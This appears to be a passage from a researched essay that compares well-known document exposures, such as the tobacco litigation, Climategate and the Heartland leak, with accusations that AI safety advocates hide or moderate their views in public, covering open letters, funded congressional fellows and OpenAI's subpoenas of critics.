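The other companies permanently lost the argument about smoking, but they kept selling cigarettes, and the ruling did less damage to their business than one might expect. Kessler barred them from calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar" and ordered them to publish corrections, which did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. She refused the government's request for $14 billion in remedies because an appeal court had ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law did not let her take past profits. CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* quotes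 a financial analyst who called the decision a complete win for the companies "from a business perspective".

### The climate emails of 2009

On 17 November 2009 an anonymous poster on a climate-sceptic blog announced the release of files from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. The unit compiles one of the main records of land temperature. An unidentified intruder had copied more than 1,000 emails and 3,000 other documents from its server. The story reached newspapers around the world less than three weeks before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen.

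Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data, keeping opponents' papers out of journals and deleting messages to avoid freedom of information requests. The phrases they quoted most came from Phil Jones, the unit's director, who had written about using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in certain tree-ring records. Scientists use tree rings to estimate temperatures before thermometers existed, but some of these records suggest cooling in recent decades, when thermometers show warming. For a graph in a 1999 World Meteorological Organization report, the scientists had cut such a record short and joined measured temperatures to it.

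Several bodies investigated. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010) concluded that the two phrases were colloquial and probably not part of a "systematic attempt to mislead". The MPs found no sign that Jones had tried to subvert peer review, and said he had followed common practice in his field when he refused to share data. But they criticized the unit for a culture of non-disclosure, which the university had supported. The deputy information commissioner had indicated that someone might have broken the Freedom of Information Act, but too long ago to be prosecuted.

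The university's own review, led by Sir Muir Russell, went into more detail and concluded that the scientists' honesty and rigour were not in doubt. It found the 1999 graph misleading because neither the caption nor the text explained what the scientists had done. It also found a consistent failure to be open and evidence that someone might have deleted emails to make them unavailable to future requests. In the United States, Penn State cleared Michael Mann, the climate scientist who had corresponded with Jones, on all four charges it examined.

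Montford's report *Climategate Inquiries* objected that the British investigations were hurried, that their terms were unclear and that the unit had been allowed to suggest which of its own papers an expert panel should examine. Some of this is fair. The MPs held only one session of oral evidence because an election was near, and the university had commissioned two of the inquiries into itself. But the Russell team also obtained temperature readings directly from the original sources and found that anyone could do the same and calculate the trend, a result that did not depend on how the university had chosen its reviewers.

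Climategate's effect on public opinion is better documented than the Wedge Document's. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) draws on surveys of 2,164 American adults in autumn 2008 and another 1,001 starting in late December 2009, about a month after the story reached the mainstream news.

| Survey answer | Autumn 2008 | Winter 2009–10 | May 2011 |
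|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Human activities are the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| Trust scientists on global warming | About 83% | 74% | 76% |

The emails cannot explain all of the fall. Only 29% of respondents had heard of them, and about a quarter had followed the story. Of those who followed it, 53% said it made them trust climate scientists less, 43% said it made no difference and 5% said it made them trust scientists more, so about one American adult in eight reported losing trust. Gallup had already recorded falling concern in spring 2009, months before anyone posted the emails, and Leiserowitz and colleagues also point to rising unemployment, shrinking news coverage and a very cold December.

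The reported loss of trust was heavily partisan. Among people who had followed the story, 80% of conservatives but only 9% of liberals said they trusted scientists less. The percentages are rough because the groups total fewer than 300 people, but sampling error doesn't explain a gap that large. The researchers also relied on people's own accounts, given after the event, of how the story had changed their views, and someone who had always distrusted climate scientists could easily name the emails as the reason.

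By May 2011 trust was only two points above its low, within the margin of error, so the surveys show that it stopped falling but not that it recovered. Scientists were still much more trusted on the subject than politicians, religious leaders or the news media had been in the winter survey.

Public curiosity about the emails faded fast. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith tracked Google searches and found that spikes of sceptical interest lasted a few months at most. In Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014), Anderegg compared the speed of the decline to that of the scandal over golfer Tiger Woods's affair. He said the results contradicted the belief that the emails had permanently damaged public trust, but search data cannot show what people think, as Carbon Brief's *What Google searches can and can't reveal about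 climate skepticism* pointed out. DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) reported that a separate study later that year found sceptical blogs' interest in the emails kept growing long after the wider public's had faded.

The scientists suffered most in the first months. Jones stepped aside as director during the inquiry, and he and others received death threats. He later said he had contemplated suicide several times. Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists. The first British inquiry reported four months after the leak, too late to prevent any of this. The lasting reform was in record-keeping, and by January 2011 the university was hiring staff to build a public repository for the unit's data, according to Carbon Brief's *'Time to move on'* (2011).

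### The Heartland Institute documents of 2012

The Heartland Institute had for years been one of the most active opponents of climate policy in the United States. On 20 February 2012, Peter Gleick, a hydrologist who ran a California research group called the Pacific Institute, confessed on the Huffington Post that he had obtained some of Heartland's internal papers by deception. He said that an anonymous sender had mailed him what looked like a description of Heartland's climate strategy. To check it, he emailed Heartland under someone else's name and received papers prepared for its board. On 14 February he had sent all of these documents anonymously to a group of journalists and climate bloggers.

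The board papers included a budget and a fundraising plan. They listed donors and payments to sceptical scientists, and described a plan to spend $100,000 on school materials that would present human influence on the climate as a major scientific controversy. The school plan was embarrassing and new to most readers. But the papers didn't contradict Heartland's public position, because it had never hidden that it rejected mainstream climate science and wanted others to do the same.

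The anonymous document was a two-page strategy memo containing the line critics quoted most, about "dissuading teachers from teaching science". Heartland said it was a fake, and journalists found reasons to be suspicious. According to the memo, a foundation of the industrialist Charles Koch had given $200,000 in 2011. The actual gift was $25,000, and $200,000 was the amount Heartland hoped to receive in 2012, according to its fundraising plan. The memo also mentioned Gleick by name. He denied writing it, and nobody has proved who did. Meyer's admission that the Wedge Document was genuine allowed critics to move on to its contents. Heartland never made such an admission about the memo, and much of the coverage was about whether it was forged and what Gleick had done.

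Gleick apologized for what he called a serious lapse of judgment. He had resigned a few days earlier as chair of the American Geophysical Union's task force on scientific ethics. He also gave up a seat he was about to take on the board of the National Center for Science Education, the group that had helped the Dover parents. He went on leave from the Pacific Institute and returned that June, after the institute announced that outside lawyers had found evidence supporting his account. Prosecutors did not charge him.

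Heartland lost some money over the leak. The General Motors Foundation, whose donations the papers had revealed, stopped giving in March 2012. Heartland lost much more after it put up a billboard in Chicago that May with a picture of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, as an example of someone who believed in global warming. It took the sign down within a day, but several corporate donors left, even though they had stayed through weeks of coverage of the papers Gleick leaked.

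### Which conditions went with lasting damage

| Case | Contradiction with public statements | Who judged | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette companies | Flat and repeated, about whether smoking kills | Federal judge after a nine-month trial | Fraud ruling, ordered corrections; sales continued |
| Dover | Flat for two board members; mostly partial for the Discovery Institute | Federal judge after a six-week trial | Policy banned, board voted out; the Institute survived |
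| Climate emails | Widely alleged; inquiries confirmed secretiveness and one misleading graph | MPs and university inquiries | Lower trust, mainly among conservatives; more open data |
| Heartland | None in the papers known to be genuine | Nobody with power to rule on Heartland | Few donors lost over the leak; Gleick lost positions |

The worst lasting damage came when evidence flatly contradicted what people had been told about something they cared about. Tobacco companies had told smokers that nobody knew whether cigarettes could kill them. In Dover, voters and the judge learned that Bonsell and Buckingham had denied under oath making remarks that witnesses had heard. The Discovery Institute mostly avoided flat denials and lost much less, and Heartland had no public denial for its papers to contradict. Embarrassment alone seems to wear off, except among people who were already hostile.

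It also mattered whether anyone could compel documents and rule on them. People can dispute the context or authorship of a single leaked memo, or say they never read it. This was much harder for the cigarette companies once courts had millions of their pages, and the drafts of *Pandas* came out only because the parents' lawyers subpoenaed them. Newspapers and officials can also rely on a court's finding without going through the evidence themselves. The climate inquiries had less authority than a court, and critics could more easily dismiss them.

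But a body with the power to investigate can clear people as well as condemn them, and the outcome in these cases depended on the merits of their claims. The climate scientists' main claim held up under investigation because independent temperature records showed the same warming. The cigarette companies had no evidence of that kind, and at Dover the board's own experts conceded much of the case against intelligent design. Heartland's position on climate was also weak, but the leak did the institute little lasting harm. Exposing a group with a weak case seems to do lasting damage only if one of the other conditions is also met.

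Four cases prove very little about exposure in general, especially since leaks that changed nothing are mostly forgotten, so a sample of well-known ones exaggerates how much harm exposure does. The conditions were also worked out after the results were known, and they tend to occur together, because people sue when they think they can prove a lie. Four cases are too few to show which condition mattered most. In psychology experiments, people who learn that a speaker has an ulterior motive usually judge that speaker less sincere, but a short session with a stranger is a poor guide to how an organization's reputation holds up over years.

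The two cases that met all three conditions were also the only two in which the law made the speakers' state of mind relevant, since fraud depends on what a speaker knew and the Lemon test depended on a school board's purpose. Most advocates who lobby a legislature for an ordinary bill do not have to defend their knowledge or motives in court.

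## What is on record about moderated messages in AI safety advocacy

AI safety advocates' own essays and arguments with one another are the best record of what they believe and what they leave out in public. Reporters and critics have added funding records, one private email and many accusations.

### Warnings made in public

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which made it public that leading people in the field feared extinction. But the signers didn't ask for any law in the statement. A signer might have wanted voluntary testing or a worldwide ban, so the statement is poor evidence of what the signers wanted governments to do.

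Later texts were more specific. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, will kill everybody if anyone builds it with methods like today's, and they want governments to stop the work. A month later the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, launched an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories.

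"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its co-founders were among the first 1,134 employees of AI companies to sign, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The tools were for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They also acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape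 the wording.

The letter opens with the hope that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", and adds that this is not guaranteed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was blunter when he reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, writing that it raised his hope that "we will manage to not die". People with very different fears could support the same request. Amodei signed this milder text, but he had signed the extinction statement three years earlier, so anyone who looked him up could find his stronger view. It is harder to know what an advocate fears if they have only ever signed or made milder statements.

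### Reasons for saying less

In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour accused much of the field of hiding its real views. In their post *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they described reasoning they said they had heard from too many people. People who reason this way think it would be best if progress stopped toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. But they consider a stop politically impossible, and they think asking for one would make officials less willing to listen to smaller requests. So they make only the smaller requests, avoid outright falsehoods and are otherwise "tactical in what I say".

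Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to test its models for dangerous abilities as they grow and to hold back if its safeguards fall short. ARC Evals, a testing group that promoted these policies, presented them as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour said that many people who praised the policies privately believed a saner world would already have stopped. They thought this public praise made anyone who openly called for a stop look fringe, and that AI companies used this against the two of them in meetings.

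They did not quote anyone by name who had admitted to this. They singled out the researcher Paul Christiano for his silence, and he replied that he did not think he had ever hidden his views on the dangers of AI or the advantages of going more slowly. The post is therefore mainly evidence that two well-connected critics believed the practice was common.

Better evidence came from the discussion of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. One participant had recently talked to a number of people in or near AI policy jobs while helping to assess grants. The participant believed that many of them argued for regulation by warning that AI could help someone develop a biological weapon, although they worried more about an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. They led with bioweapons because that case was easier to defend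 and officials were more likely to take it seriously. On this account, they believed their bioweapon warnings, which some critics have called a pretext for controlling AI.

The participant also explained how caution spreads among advocates. Suppose some newcomers get a meeting with congressional staff and propose a licensing scheme. They don't know which coalitions matter or which ideas could pass, and the staff politely dismiss them. When an established group brings a similar proposal six months later, the staff already associate it with amateurs. Established advocates therefore want newcomers to learn Washington's norms first, which may include avoiding anything that sounds like science fiction.

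This last step was a guess, and the participant admitted to having far less experience of government than the people under discussion, who might be right that talk of superintelligence would discredit them. The participant had heard second-hand that one advocate in Washington lost standing for speaking openly about AI takeover. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it shows how a group can come to sound more moderate than its members without anyone planning it.

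Another participant brought up an exchange in the Senate. Senator Gary Peters had asked Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny answered that he didn't know and that the question was really difficult. He then listed measures he thought sensible either way, such as independent testing and tracking large amounts of computing power. The participant thought Matheny was privately more worried than this and that such answers mislead people about what experts believe.

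A third person found the answer disappointing but said it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. Someone can be honestly unsure when AGI will arrive and still be alarmed by it, and nobody in the discussion cited anything Matheny had said in private. His answer shows only that an expert asked directly about catastrophe chose to talk about policy.

### Whether leaving it out is dishonest

Leahy and Alfour called the practice lying, which they defined as hiding beliefs in ways that predictably lead people to believe false things. Alfour's follow-up, *On lies and liars*, widened the definition to any communication that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. This includes ambiguity and sincere remarks by people who repeat their group's bad arguments. Alfour also reported a conversation with a critic who defended lies of omission and planned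 to keep their most relevant opinions out of public view. This is the plainest admission in the dispute, but the critic is anonymous and the account comes from an opponent.

One reader of the original post objected that hiding a belief may be misleading but that hardly anyone calls it a lie. The same reader saw nothing dishonest in campaigning for a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance, as long as they don't misstate their preference elsewhere.

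The minimum-wage comparison fits the size of a demand better than the reason behind it. Legislators can guess that a campaigner for $15 would also welcome $20, and the same argument about low pay supports both figures. A senator who hears a case about bioweapons or fraud may not realize that the speaker expects AI to kill everyone, because nothing in the case suggests it.

Others said that Leahy and Alfour had misread what their opponents believed. One person wrote that well-designed scaling policies, if required by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5%, partly by halting development where necessary. Another wanted scientists to speak plainly about catastrophic risk but thought a general pause would be bad policy. This person compared the question to climate change, where scientists had helped by saying the danger was real, but pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt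 the cause. Neither was hiding a wish for a pause. A third participant did want one, and was happy to say on the record that they would press a magic button to stop AGI for 50 years, but saw no great need to get everyone else to say the same.

These replies narrow the accusation, because advocates can't conceal a goal they don't hold. An advocate may also wish for a halt in an ideal world without working toward one, and if they think a halt is out of reach, they may want only reports from a reporting bill. The replies do not answer the complaint about extinction. An advocate who fears extinction but doesn't mention it when explaining to a legislator why a bill matters is withholding something the legislator would probably want to know. The participant who had talked to policy staff did not consider this a lie, since politicians and lobbyists leave out a great deal, but was still troubled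 that officials might hear no serious warning until it was too late. Another participant suggested that organizations publish what they would ideally like alongside what they are currently asking for.

### The California bill and the case for bluntness

In mid-2025, a few months before his book came out, Soares returned to the subject in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published on MIRI's website. He wrote that many people in the field, especially in policy work, were "far too cowardly" in what they said. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested only that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

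Soares's main example was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares was friends with some of the people who helped draft it, and had advised them to be much more explicit that AI threatened extinction and to demand rules with real force. They wrote a milder bill, and the legislature weakened it further. After the veto, one of these friends concluded that the advice had been wrong, because a slightly weaker bill might have become law.

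Soares concluded the opposite. Politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance had objected that AI regulation would hold America back against China or protect the big companies from new competitors. He took this to mean they had not understood that the danger was extinction. He thought their confusion was natural, since people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual safety reports. A request that small, he wrote, looks "fishy". His summary understates the bill, which would also have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. But he was right that people may become suspicious when the proposed remedy is so small compared with the stated danger.

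He admitted that the veto fitted his friend's theory as well as his own. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he also recalled telling the drafters that a bill about extinction would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public debate, though he warned that he might be remembering this in a way that flattered him. So he and the drafters had partly different aims, since they wanted a law and he cared more about what people would learn from the fight over it.

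One critic in the same comments thought that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and could not see who would have switched to supporting it, certainly not the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against the bill. The critic also said it was unfair to present the people who worked on SB 1047 as timid, because they were willing to call the lack of constraints on AI companies ridiculous. In this critic's view, Washington had become more receptive to talk of extreme risk almost entirely because AI had improved.

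Soares had some evidence that bluntness could work. He and Yudkowsky had asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified endorsement, and one said they had no time to read it. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 conceded that such endorsements did not fit their own view of what Washington would accept, but added that success in 2025 did not show that bluntness would have worked in 2023. Praising a book is also easier than voting for a bill. Soares reported that some members of Congress had praised the book in private but that none would yet endorse it in public, so the politicians were moderating their messages too.

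Some advocates don't repeat Soares's message simply because they disagree with it. One participant, speaking for people who put the risk nearer to 25% than to 90%, argued that a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures worse, and compared its supporters to the leftists in Iran who had confidently demanded an end to the Shah's rule. Someone else answered that people with such doubts often tell outsiders that stopping is naive, and leave out that they would want to stop if it could be done well. The first participant admitted, "I've sometimes done so," and promised to say more consistently that it would be better if nobody were building such systems. This is slight evidence, but it is a first-hand account from someone with no motive to make moderates look bad.

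### Funded fellows in Congress

Advocates had mostly been accusing each other of hiding their beliefs when, in October 2023, reporters raised the question of hidden money. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. The three senators who led the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow who dealt with AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow straight from OpenAI.

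This is legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for such staff. One objection came from Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who thought that the network's focus on human survival would distract Congress from present harms such as bias and misinformation. They complained that the network talked about little besides catastrophe, and did not accuse it of hiding its fears.

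The other objection was about disclosure. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the link to Open Philanthropy. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a nominally independent foundation. The funders also had close ties to the AI company Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in it, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to its president.

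Open Philanthropy and Horizon responded to most of this. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said that the organization had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He denied that its staff or grantees were acting for money, and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies like Anthropic most. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his Anthropic shares to philanthropy. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing that June, which also weakens the theory of a plot on the company's behalf. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the fellowship had no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk.

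Politico found a document that complicates the denial about screening. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's web page no longer included this language by the time Politico looked. The document shows that the programme began with a preference, but not that Horizon rejected anyone for disagreeing. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

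Fortune's Lazzaro (2023) summarized Politico's report as showing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" goes too far, because Politico had taken many of the placements from Horizon's own website, and Open Philanthropy stated on its website that fellows would help draft legislation. But a voter or another senator's staff would have had to know which websites to check to learn this.

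Politico also obtained a private email that Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, sent on 19 April 2023 to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations. It contained a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. Alstott said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email and explained that the plan was not yet final. That may well be why he wanted it kept private, but the plan could already influence the staff who had seen it, while the public could not respond to it.

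This email is the closest thing to a leaked strategy memo among the documents critics have used against AI safety groups, but it reveals much less than the Wedge Document did. In the passages Politico quoted, the secrets were a proposal and its author's name, with no sign of a larger aim. Alstott was also open about his fears, and testified to a Senate panel that September about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said that such testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

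Open Philanthropy is closely tied to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. In an online discussion headed *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, one member complained that the report made ordinary grants look like "shadowy tendrils". Another thought it was fair to question the movement's relations with AI companies. This member cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Elmore had written that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigning for a pause because they could lose influence with those companies. If Elmore is right, advocates were moderating their message for the industry as well as for legislators.

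A month after the Politico report, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Some commentators blamed effective altruists on the board. Altman returned to his job within days.

### What effective altruism told newcomers

Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023) makes the most thorough case that the movement speaks differently to different people. It argues that effective altruism has always had two projects. Its books and press coverage presented it as a way to help the world's poorest people through charities with proven results, while on its own forums, leaders and committed members cared more about AI and other threats to humanity's survival. Vague phrases such as "doing good" covered both projects, so the first could lend credibility to the second and bring in recruits for it.

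Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading the movement's online discussions without taking part. She built a database of more than 12,000 texts and based her analysis on 4,836 of them, including 1,197 from three community forums. She also used archived web pages to track changes in organizations' wording and traced funding between them. She chose not to interview members because she expected interviews to be less candid than the forums, given that the movement publishes guides on how to talk to outsiders and advises members to consult its central organization before speaking to journalists.

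Her best evidence comes from the movement's founders and leaders. In 2012 its co-founder William MacAskill wrote approvingly that new members tended to start with global poverty or animal suffering and were then often convinced by arguments about existential risk. Later he and another leader, Benjamin Todd, acknowledged that the public wrongly thought the movement was only about donating to the poor.

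These passages show that leaders knew about the gap and had seen recruits move from one cause to the other. They are weaker evidence of deception. MacAskill was describing people who heard an argument and changed their minds, and Todd was complaining about the misunderstanding in public. Gleiberman herself writes that the AI agenda was "hidden in plain sight". Open Philanthropy announced AI safety as a priority in 2016, and from that year 80,000 Hours, the movement's career advice service, consistently listed AI and related threats first among the world's most pressing problems. Anyone who looked up either organization could have learned this, but a donor who knew only about malaria nets had little reason to.

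In a second paper, *Effective Altruism: doing transhumanism better*, Gleiberman calls the movement a Trojan horse for transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. This is a much bolder claim than saying that leaders cared about AI while the public heard about malaria, because it means that their concern about AI risk serves a wish to bring about a transhuman future. Some founders of the field, including Yudkowsky, were openly transhumanist, and the first paper traces this history, but Yudkowsky now wants to stop the technology that was supposed to deliver that future.

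Her evidence concerns the recruitment of donors and volunteers. It doesn't show what AI policy groups tell legislators, and the funder of the fellows in Congress said they were there to work on the same technologies the insiders worried about.

### Sacks, Kwon and the subpoenas

By 2025 the accusers included a White House official and an AI company. On 14 October David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded to something Clark had posted publicly by writing on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to their own advantage. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

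Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Amodei rejected the charge against Anthropic and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance's call for AI that benefits people. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended the company.

Leahy accused people in AI safety of understating their fear of disaster, while Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating the fear to get rules that suited it. Both could be right about different people, but not about the same person addressing the same audience. Settling the matter would require documents showing what someone at Anthropic privately believed, and a public post by a co-founder can't show that.

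Sacks also spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", a supposed network of wealthy donors and groups who spread fear of AI. When Fortune (2025) asked Open Philanthropy about the charge, a spokesperson said that scientific progress had greatly improved human life and that AI had enormous potential, but also posed "some unprecedented risks", a view "shared by leaders across the political spectrum". This was a mild answer from a foundation that had spent years on threats to human survival. Avoiding the word "extinction" may have been sensible when answering a charge of doom-mongering, but it was another small case of moderation.

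Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, caused a similar stir the same week. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that he and Sacks had separately suggested that some safety advocates were less virtuous than they seemed and were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Kwon was defending subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) that OpenAI had sent to critics as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Musk was trying to stop OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, and OpenAI suggested that he might be behind some of its opponents.

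NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names several, including the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity that does not specialize in AI. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation, received two in August, one for Encode and one for himself (Krietzberg, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, 2025).

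Calvin said that a sheriff had served him at home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a state AI transparency law that Encode had supported. He accused the company of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Tyler Johnston, who runs another of the groups, the Midas Project, denied that Musk had funded it. Kwon presented the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

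Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, and OpenAI was entitled to find out whether Musk, its opponent in court, was paying for campaigns against it. But messages to lawmakers about a transparency law were unlikely to show whether he was. They could well reveal a gap between what a group tells legislators and what it tells its allies, as subpoenas did with the tobacco companies' files and the drafts of *Pandas*. The dispute that October was about the demands themselves and their effect on small groups that had to hire lawyers.

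Suspicion that safety warnings were a trick to shut out competitors had been common in the administration since at least February 2025, when Vance suggested as much about AI companies in a speech in Paris. In 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that officials were reconsidering after a powerful new model arrived. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic. His report fits the view of the critic who told Soares that better AI had done more than better messaging to open minds in Washington. By that July OpenAI, which had demanded Encode's correspondence with lawmakers a year earlier, was helping to write the letter that asked Washington for a way to slow AI down. Altman was telling reporters that this was "in everyone's interest".

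## Where the comparison with AI safety advocacy holds and where it fails

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the Wedge Document and AI safety advocacy, but critics have often made the underlying accusation of a hidden agenda. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* makes much the same charge as Gleiberman, that effective altruism's work on poverty drew attention away from a long-standing interest in AI. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a hostile commentary from September 2026, claims that AI safety activists posed as neutral experts while "quietly advancing a hyper political project".

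These critics say that AI safety advocates make a respectable public case with a larger aim behind it, as Barbara Forrest said of the Discovery Institute. The comparison holds in some respects, but most of what lost the Dover board its case is absent from AI safety advocacy.

| Feature | Intelligent design | AI safety advocacy | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording changes with the audience | Yes | Yes, for some advocates | Yes |
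| Modest demand as a first step | Yes, in the memo | Yes, for some groups, at times openly | Partly |
| Private records that courts can obtain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspicion spreads to third parties | Yes, by legal rule | Yes, in political argument | Partly |
| Larger worry or aim widely known | Not before 2005 | Yes, since 2023 | No |
| Backers' motives can void a law | Yes, at the time | No | No |
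| A state may pursue the larger aim | No | Yes | No |
| One organization behind the plan | Largely | No | Partly |
| Scientific standing | Rejected | Disputed among experts | No |

### What the two movements share

The clearest likeness to the Discovery Institute's habits is that some AI policy staff reportedly lead with the risk of bioweapons although they worry more about an AI takeover. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who attends meetings on AI risk as a sceptic, writes in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) that people who think AGI is inevitable developed a policy language that others could share. Everyone can support "safety" and "responsibility", so the words create a temporary overlap between people with incompatible worldviews. The Discovery Institute used "teach the controversy" in a similar way.

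The Institute saved its strongest language for supporters, but some AI safety groups direct theirs at the general public. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, pays YouTube creators to spread its warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos had titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000.

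AI companies face the same charge of saying one thing and backing another. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules while Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", spent millions on at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given the group $25 million. OpenAI said the gift was personal, and Brockman had written in 2025 that supporting AI did not mean opposing regulation. He may well want some rules and dislike others. Safety advocates who ask for a small bill and hope for a larger one deserve the same benefit of the doubt.

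Advocates also discuss modest steps as a way to larger ones. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, urges them to take up ordinary people's complaints about AI because these "may be the gateway that gets x-risk [existential risk] on the table". This is close to the idea of a wedge, but the article set it out in public, where any legislator could read it. There is also a practical reason to start with these complaints. Zeff mentions a study in which American voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophic risks.

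Most campaigns start with issues voters already care about. The comparison with the Wedge Document becomes uncomfortable only when advocates choose a demand mainly for what it will lead to and do not say so to the people they ask for support. Leahy and Alfour accused their colleagues of roughly this.

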